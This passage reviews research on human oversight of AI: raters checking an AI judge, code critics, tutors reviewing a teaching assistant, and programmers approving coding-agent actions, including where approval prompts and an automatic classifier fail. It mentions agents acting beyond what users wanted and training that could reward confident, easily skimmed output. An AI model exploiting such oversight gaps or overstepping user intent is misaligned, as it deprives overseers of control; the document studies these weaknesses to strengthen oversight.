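When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together and found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

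The label accounts for only a small part of the error. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers' final marks were 1.38 points away from a fair mark that they could work out by counting. Much of that gap may come from anchoring on the first mark they saw, and some may reflect their own views of what the work deserved.

Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, so they may have chosen the rating partly to justify the mark. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which fits poorly with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more competent.

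The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as one of the most striking findings, but some of the subgroups' confidence intervals overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference, whereas more experienced experts in the pathology study relied less on the AI.

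## Raters checking the factual claims of AI answers with AI help

In the heart-sound study and most experiments like it, people saw an AI's answer to every case. Agarwal and colleagues suggested letting the AI handle some cases alone and people handle the others. An AI could also gather material for people without giving them its answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their reviewers were raters, people who judge AI outputs so that developers can use those judgments to train and test models.

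The raters judged whether individual sentences were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, states that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three specially trained raters had already labelled each sentence, and Jain and colleagues treated the majority label as the truth. The raters in the experiments were online workers who lacked this training but could search the web.

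Jain and colleagues also built an AI judge, a language model that grades another AI system's output. For each sentence, it went through five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for support and for contradictions.
3. It picked out the most relevant quotes.
4. It explained whether the quotes supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

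They ran the AI judge 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority as the confidence in that verdict. For example, if 24 of 33 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 73% confidence.

### Dividing the sentences by confidence

The AI judge was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on average. A majority vote among several raters raised their accuracy to 80.6%, which was still below the AI judge's. (An appendix puts the majority figure at 84.7%.)

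However, the AI judge was much less accurate when its runs disagreed with one another. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI judge's for the other 1,638. Using the raters' verdicts added about 30 correct ones and raised accuracy over the full set to 89.3%, higher than the raters or the AI judge achieved alone.

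Under this division of work, even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The AI judge made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences that never went to a person because the judge's confidence was above the cut-off. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences. However, a range of other cut-offs also did better than the AI judge alone.

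### Nine kinds of help

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI judge could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI judge's output, with warnings that it could be misleading.

In the table below, "search results" means the full list of queries and snippets. "Quotes" are the few passages the AI judge selected, which a program had checked word for word against the search results. Raters who saw quotes could also open the search results. In the "debate" condition, raters saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

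| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI judge was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | ≈72% | ≈64% | 68.7% |
| Quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Debate | ≈69% | ≈58% | 64.9% |
| Verdict only | ≈78% or more | ≈53–57% | ≈68–70% |
| Quotes and reasoning, with or without confidence | ≈78% or more | ≈53–57% | ≈68–70% |
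| Verdict and confidence | ≈78% | ≈53% | ≈67% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | ≈43% | 69.8% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | ≈46% | ≈69% |

Figures marked ≈ are estimates calculated from the published regression coefficients and averages, and may be off by two or three points.

Raters without help misjudged 38.5% of the sentences that the AI judge got wrong, so Jain and colleagues count over-reliance only when raters with help misjudge a larger share. By this standard, the last three kinds of help in the table caused significant over-reliance. Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict did worse than chance on these sentences.

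Raters still followed wrong verdicts when they were shown the confidence, even though it was 62% or less for all 280 sentences and should have made them cautious.

The table also shows how well raters could tell the AI judge's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Unaided raters reached the same verdict as the judge in 71% of the cases where it was right and 38% of those where it was wrong, a gap of about 33 points. Raters shown reasoning and a verdict agreed with the judge more often both when it was right (86%) and when it was wrong (about 57%), so the gap hardly changed. With quotes alone, the figures were 79% and 36%, and the gap grew to 43 points.

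Quotes were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences. But the evidence is modest (p = 0.023), since Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with unaided raters, and one of nine may look good by chance. The harm from combining reasoning with a verdict is much better established (p < 0.001), and it appeared again when they repeated the comparison with a bonus for accuracy.

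Debate seems to have had little effect. Many raters may have ignored it because it gave them twice as much text as any other kind of help and the AI judge had not been trained to argue for both sides.

The best kind of help also depends on how often the AI judge is right. Going by the table, reasoning and a verdict would help more than quotes if the judge was right about more than roughly three quarters of the sentences. But raters may be unnecessary when the judge is that accurate.

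### When the raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues reran the version with quotes and let people from the earlier experiments take part, so that there would be enough ratings for a majority vote. When the majority verdicts were used for the 280 uncertain sentences, accuracy over the full set was 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unaided raters.

However, the unaided verdicts in that comparison came from the first experiment, when the raters had less practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Dividing the work with these raters gave 90.3% accuracy, and dividing it with raters who saw quotes gave 90.5%. Much of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

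Even with practice, raters did worse when they saw the full output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, those who saw the quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who worked unaided. An organisation that tested this kind of help only on beginners and found it harmless would miss the later drop in accuracy.

### Why quotes and explanations act differently

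An explanation should help a reviewer find a mistake only if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task from scratch. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) use this idea to explain over-reliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their account, people choose between doing the task themselves, checking the AI's answer and simply accepting it by weighing the effort of each against what they stand to gain.

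In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, since solving the maze took little effort. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it clearly reduced over-reliance. Writing the same path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace the directions through the maze. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers.

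The DeepMind results partly fit this account. A short quote makes checking easier because a rater can quickly read it and compare it with the sentence. The AI judge's reasoning is also quick to read, but a rater has to go back to the sources to find out whether it is sound. The maze explanations were also easier to check than written reasoning because every wrong path contained a visible error, whereas an argument about algae can be wrong and still read smoothly.

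However, every kind of help made raters slower than unaided raters, including the kinds that caused over-reliance, so saving effort does not fully explain their behavior. They may have read the reasoning and believed it, which would be strong automation bias, or they may have spent all the extra time reading rather than checking.

Money also had different effects in the two settings. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance when people earned 50 cents per correct maze than when they earned one cent. At DeepMind, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. On sentences the AI judge got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the judge's reasoning and verdict still did far worse. One possible reason is that extra effort may not settle a factual claim, whereas it always exposes a wrong path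 in a maze.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that an AI's explanations often made people trust it more without improving their decisions. In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps showing the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Other studies in the review found problems with explanations that were too complicated or too simple.

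Romeo and Conti put more hope in getting people to verify. They cite a hiring experiment in which participants who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, though this may be partly because those participants differed from the others in other ways. In the same experiment, warning participants that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more, whereas stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Participants checked less when the screen combined everything into one overall score for each candidate, but their decisions were no worse.

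Romeo and Conti see a tension between two results. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that easier explanations help, but in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, making people work harder helped. The results are compatible if the effort has to go into the case itself, because working through an explanation that is hard to understand takes effort without bringing the reviewer closer to the facts.

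### OpenAI's code critic

An AI can also help reviewers by looking for faults instead of defending a verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that wrote critiques of computer code. OpenAI has since released far stronger models, but the experiment is an early example of what people add when an AI does most of the fault-finding.

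To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from the rankings. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them.

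CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the mistakes people had already caught in ChatGPT's code, so the detection rates don't directly apply to ordinary work.

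CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = predicted quality + k × number of passages criticised

A higher k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training models, because that depends on how much harm missed bugs and false reports each do.

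In a further test, contractors could edit critiques drafted by CriticGPT. The edited critiques were more complete than those written by people working alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they contributed mostly by removing invented bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critic, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged, so the difference does not measure how much the critique helped reviewers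 find problems. The critique may also have swayed some reviewers toward a lower rating.

An early critic's comments did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running the code. The critic often missed the bugs too.

### Pooled results from 420 papers

People found more bugs with CriticGPT's help than without it, but they and CriticGPT together found no more than CriticGPT alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern when they pooled 1,955 experimental results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, in tasks ranging from making decisions to creating content.

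They measured differences with Hedges' g, which makes results on different scales comparable:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

It also includes a small correction for small samples.

| Comparison | Results pooled | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

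If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But when experimenters also tested the AI alone, people with AI usually did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. Their g was 0.64 when they compared people with AI to people alone, and −0.23 when they compared them to the better of the person or the AI alone.

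The second comparison is demanding because it picks the better performer, the person or the AI, after the results are in. Someone setting up a team may not know in advance which will do better, and the winner's score includes any luck that helped it win. The estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments, though it remains statistically significant. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, so the estimate of 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

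AI help raised people's scores most in experiments where the AI was better than the person at the task. Some of that gain may come simply from people following the AI's advice.

This could also explain why explanations look more helpful in the pooled results than in the DeepMind study. In the pooled results, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their scores.

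Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of the work, which fits DeepMind's gain from dividing the sentences. However, these comparisons are between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as ideas for further experiments.

AI agents did most of the work on the meta-analysis. They screened 15,495 records, passed 2,403 to full-paper review and extracted data from the 420 papers they kept. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of the three stages, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. An AI agent from a different developer checked another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

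These samples are too small to rule out many errors. Finding no mistakes in 30 papers is compatible with an overall error rate of almost 10%. Wrongly rejected papers are even harder to find. If the screening agent wrongly rejected 1% of the 13,092 records it turned down, that would be about 131 papers. A random sample of 30 records would include about 25 rejections, and there is a 78% chance that none of those 25 would be a wrongly rejected paper.

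## Tutors reviewing a teaching assistant's conversations for three months

Most reviewers in these experiments worked for a session or two, and the experimenters could score them against correct answers. In an ordinary job, people do the same review task every week and may never learn whether they were right. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors through three months of such work. They studied how the tutors experienced the task and whether a better screen could improve it, but did not measure how many faults the tutors caught.

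### The review task

The tutors worked on a statistics course at the researchers' university. The course's 159 students used a chat window to discuss their weekly exercises with ALA, an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching classes and grading exercises, each tutor had to review at least five of these conversations a week.

The review screen showed the log of one conversation, without the student's name, and had a form for "normative feedback", a judgement of how ALA should have behaved. A tutor might judge, for example, that ALA had given away too much of a solution. Tutors had to read the whole conversation to make this judgement, and one of them complained that the form allowed only two possible verdicts.

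Students had 2,493 interactions with ALA during the course. If each interaction was a separate conversation, eight tutors each reading five a week for twelve weeks would cover 480 of them, or about 19%.

The review was asynchronous, so the tutors' feedback could improve only later answers. For the first two months, the lecturer did not let the feedback change the assistant, because students were using it and the lecturer wanted to see how good the feedback was first.

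One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings with the course's teaching assistants and took notes without joining the discussion. After six and twelve weeks, the researchers held one-hour workshops in which the tutors wrote down their experiences and sorted them into themes. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires, which let the researchers compare the review task with the rest of the tutoring job. None of the researchers helped run the course, which made it easier for tutors to criticise it.

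### Five characteristics of good oversight work

Faas and colleagues grouped the tutors' experiences under five characteristics of good oversight work:

- **Stimulating:** the work is varied, draws on different skills and seems worth doing.
- **Mastery:** reviewers understand the AI and their own role, and find out how well they are doing.
- **Autonomous:** they have a say in when and how they review.
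- **Relational:** they have contact with colleagues and with the people the AI affects.
- **Tolerable:** the workload is manageable and the demands do not conflict.

The five characteristics come from a general model of jobs in *The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024). In surveys of 573 people at three points in time, each characteristic predicted later job satisfaction, directly or through factors such as how meaningful people found their work. There was less evidence about performance, but among 108 employees, some of the characteristics correlated with their leaders' ratings of how well they worked.

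In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues applied the model to AI oversight. They ran four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by re-marking every answer and soon realized they could not finish. Participants described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One who looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly had a better time than the others in the group.

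The participants then designed better screens on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test because they wanted a reminder that they were overseeing the AI, not grading. Without that button, there may be no record of which tests anyone looked at. Another idea was a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny student answers. The researchers used these designs and the job model to draw up twelve points for designers to consider. The workshops did not test the ideas, so the tutors' semester was an early trial of several.

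### What the tutors disliked

The tutors had few complaints about autonomy or workload. They could choose their own approach, and five conversations a week was manageable. But six of the eight called the task repetitive in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. Seven also said in the first workshop that they could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. Programmers who approve a coding agent's actions one by one also tire of the repetition, but they see what happens next.

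One tutor said the review was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors had taken the job to help students, and reading old chats did not feel like helping anyone. Over the semester, they mentioned the review less and less in their weekly meetings. Practice did not seem to help much, since only one tutor's questionnaire answers showed growing mastery between weeks 5 and 9.

### Six changes

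In week 9 the researchers added five features to the screen and changed ALA itself.

| Change | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations by criteria such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control, and the work became more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation, with a comment, on a page for all tutors | It gave tutors a sense of community, and some wanted to include students |
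| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Tutors liked it but wanted comments sooner and more often |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Tutors said little about it, but one used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student, for instance to correct ALA's mistake | Some felt more effective, but students were anonymous and could not reply |
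| Change to ALA | Turned recurring points in the tutors' feedback into new instructions for ALA | Tutors saw more purpose in the review but wanted continuous updates |

The new instructions told ALA mainly to keep its explanations of context short and to give less away in its hints.

The filter helped because tutors could skip conversations that bored them. But if the course also wants to know how often ALA goes wrong across all conversations, it needs a random sample. Tutors could review some conversations picked at random and choose the rest themselves.

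Tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations with one another through private channels, and the new page gave them an approved place to do it. But more contact between tutors and students means that tutors see more of what individual students write, and Faas and colleagues warn that this can conflict with students' privacy.

The questionnaires only partly match what tutors said in the workshops. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But all but one rated the task as equally or less relational than before, even though they had praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing feature made tutors notice how little contact the task still offered. It is also possible that sharing a few odd chats did not change much.

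Even the rise in mastery is hard to attribute to any one feature. All six changes were introduced at the same time, no group of tutors kept the old screen, and the tutors used the new one for only about three weeks.

### Problems a screen cannot solve

In the second workshop, all eight tutors still said that the effect of their feedback was unclear. Faas and colleagues argue that the process was missing a step, which a better screen design could not have fixed. A tutor can see that a comment mattered only if someone uses it to change ALA and the tutor then learns what changed and whether it helped students. Feedback led to a change in ALA once during the semester, and even then the tutors did not see how the change affected students.

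This was arguably more than a problem of morale. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective overseers need the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The tutors had very little power to affect the outcome. A message thanking them for their feedback might have cheered them up, but it would not have given them more influence over ALA.

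The screen could still be useful, but only after the course starts using the feedback. If the course updated ALA every week, the screen could show each tutor which comments had led to which changes. Faas and colleagues expect that more frequent updates would help considerably.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard for ALA's behaviour. One said in the first workshop that giving feedback felt "like giving an opinion". In the second workshop, the same tutor said they had seen a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Another tutor wanted guidance "so that we are all on the same page".

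Faas and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an agreed standard for how much help ALA should give students, rather than to poor communication, which a help page might fix. Someone responsible for ALA, such as the teaching team, had to set that standard, or the decision would fall to whichever tutor opened the conversation. A screen can display the standard, show tutors where they disagree and give them a place to discuss it.

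If half the tutors want fuller hints and half want shorter ones, whoever rewrites ALA's instructions has to pick a side or find a compromise, however much feedback is collected. In this study the researchers rewrote the instructions, so they had to make such choices when they decided which recurring points to include.

This fits the framework by Gaube and colleagues, which treats time, resources and clear responsibilities as organisational matters, separate from the design of the interface. The evidence from the tutors is narrow because it comes from one course, which had deliberately held back the feedback. It shows only that six changes to a screen and one update were not enough there. The broader claim rests mostly on the persuasive reasoning that a display cannot show an effect that does not exist.

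Some tutors also found the task rewarding because they learned from how ALA answered students, a benefit that did not depend on anyone using their feedback. But Faas and colleagues are wary of designing for this benefit, because tutors who learn from ALA what a good explanation looks like may become worse at noticing when ALA explains something badly.

### Whether motivation makes reviewers more accurate

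The study's findings about motivation matter for safety only if motivation affects how well tutors review, since a bored tutor may still catch every mistake. Evidence of that effect has to come from other sources.

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 online workers to mark cells in medical images. They told some that the work would help cancer researchers, gave others no purpose, and told a third group that their work would be thrown away. The third group marked a smaller share of cells precisely than workers given no purpose, by about seven percentage points. Workers told they were helping cancer researchers labelled more images, but not significantly more accurately.

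The tutors' position was like the third group's but milder, since they suspected that their feedback went unused but nobody had told them so. However, the workers whose labels went unused did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful. They may have been careless simply because they knew that nobody would check.

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) studied autonomy in *Give Me a Choice*, an experiment in which 274 people oversaw simulated drones through ten critical situations. An AI recommended all six possible actions or narrowed them to four, two or one. People given a single option performed better because the AI was always right, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, increasingly so over time. Among people given several options, those who felt more autonomous performed better, though performing well may also have made them feel more autonomous. Because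 the AI never made mistakes, the experiment could not show whether motivated people catch more faults.

The evidence for feedback is somewhat more direct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In each of two rounds, one of the three tasks contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds but recognised the defect more often in the second.

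Practice may explain some or all of that improvement, because there was no comparison group that worked without the results. Dissanayake and colleagues could still measure a change in detection because they knew where the defects were. Participants' confidence would have been a poor substitute, because in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a hidden defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The tutors' higher ratings for mastery therefore do not show that they got better at finding ALA's mistakes.

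The course could have measured this by planting conversations with known mistakes among the real ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend such "canaries" as a direct test of whether reviewers' judgement is getting worse. Old logs are a fairly safe place for them, because no student would receive the planted answer. A wrong formula would be easy to plant, but to plant a hint that gives too much away, the teaching team would first have to agree on how much a hint should reveal.

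## Programmers approving the actions of coding agents

Unlike the tutors, who read conversations that had already ended, programmers who work with a coding agent often have to decide whether to approve an action before the agent takes it. A coding agent is a language model that can edit a software project's files and run commands on the programmer's computer until it finishes a task. Some commands delete files or publish code, so the program that runs the model stops before certain actions and asks the programmer for permission.

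### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents these prompts for its agent, Claude Code. A typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (npm test) and a question about whether to proceed. The programmer can answer yes, no, yes to this and all similar commands, or yes with an automatic check taking over from then on. Answering no stops the agent unless the programmer adds a reason, which the agent then takes into account as it continues.

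Most commands that only read files run without an approval prompt. Programmers can write standing rules that allow particular commands, forbid them, or require approval each time. The program that runs the agent enforces these rules, whereas a plain-language instruction only influences what the agent tries to do.

The command a programmer is asked to approve may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 incident reports, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents, and automatic approval to 80. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often either one leads to harm.

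### What a 93% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company connected this with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

Neither figure measures attention. Someone who rejects requests at random can have the same approval rate as someone who reads each one, as in the invented example of reviewer B. If nearly all the requests are harmless, even a careful programmer will approve nearly all of them. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

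The approval rate also excludes actions that standing rules allow without a prompt. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. The rate's rise from 93% to 97% could therefore reflect better agents, or a different mix of users and prompts, as easily as users paying less attention.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they clearly don't approve everything by reflex. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to revise it, since the option reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change.

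Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Those testers were evidently not reading most prompts carefully. But they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't their own, where a destructive command may have seemed harmless. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they rejected safe commands.

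Programmers describe themselves as more careful than that. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default, with more than one answer allowed. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so they may give a dangerous command on a real project more attention than the testers did.

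### Replacing most prompts with an automatic check

Anthropic responded with auto mode, which it introduced in March and made the default for most individual and team plans in August. Anthropic later made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. An index of AI agents can record whether an agent asks before it acts, but the record needs a date and a version number.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, because programmers can undo such edits. Most riskier actions go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at more length about anything it flags. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task. The user has to step in if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

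Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands from the testers' experiment. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands it let through, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that someone rejected or flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

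In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Programmers know what they meant, so they should judge this better than the classifier, provided they read the request. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

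### Letting the agent run and interrupting it

Before auto mode existed, many programmers had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action ran without manual approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
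| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

The higher interruption rate fits this interpretation, but it doesn't show that users catch as many problems as before. People who let the agent run have to interrupt to stop it, while those who approve every action can just answer no, so interruptions would rise even if users were no more attentive. Experienced users are also people who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some may have worked this way from the beginning.

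Most of the common reasons users interrupted the agent had little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had already received enough help to continue alone. A model classified the reasons, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check its classifications.

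Interrupting works against an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is a poor defence against a single command that deletes a database in a second. Such commands seem to be rare. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, the company's model judged 0.8%, or one in 125, to be irreversible. Mistakes among the other actions can be undone only if someone notices them.

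Experienced users may therefore have found a better way to review for errors that develop slowly, but they have given up a check on sudden, irreversible ones. That check was already weak if they were approving prompts as carelessly as the paid testers did.

### How developers say they review agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. It was uncommon for the developers to watch an agent at work, and most of their oversight happened before or after it ran. They restricted what the agent could touch, agreed on a plan with it, divided the task into small pieces and then reviewed the code it produced.

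Few of the programmers watched their agents work, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This is a reason to doubt Anthropic's suggestion that more frequent interruptions reflect active monitoring, although 17 people at well-resourced companies can't represent all users.

The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd, and they trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it and told the interviewer, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

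Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of material. That seems fair for a prototype, and one participant was happy to let an agent build one unsupervised. Another participant, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line. Tests in particular can give false reassurance, since the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had all passed the automatic checks.

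When a developer asks a coding agent to fix one problem, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the way companies build agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, while the user is also trying to get a job done, so users start to approve actions by habit. Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, they also lose skills they no longer practise.

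They add that this could affect the agents themselves. Developers may treat approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that present their work that way, which will make the next reviewer's job harder.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's test supports the idea that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, much as the tutors grew weary of repetitive logs. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from research on other activities, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The effect on training is a hypothesis, which the paper calls "potential".

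A search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw this distinction in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The autonomy study shows that programmers do adapt, but their new habits may not be safer.

The paper accepts that better explanations and logs would help, but argues that they would not solve the problem, because no interface can make up for long sessions or for a reviewer who lacks the right expertise. Better-aligned agents might need less oversight, but the paper argues that nobody has demonstrated agents that reliable, and that training on human approval could pass on the mistakes of inattentive approvers.

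Its proposed changes to design include:

- asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- grouping related actions so that users can review them together
- leaving checks that need no judgement to software
- reserving approval requests for decisions that need a person

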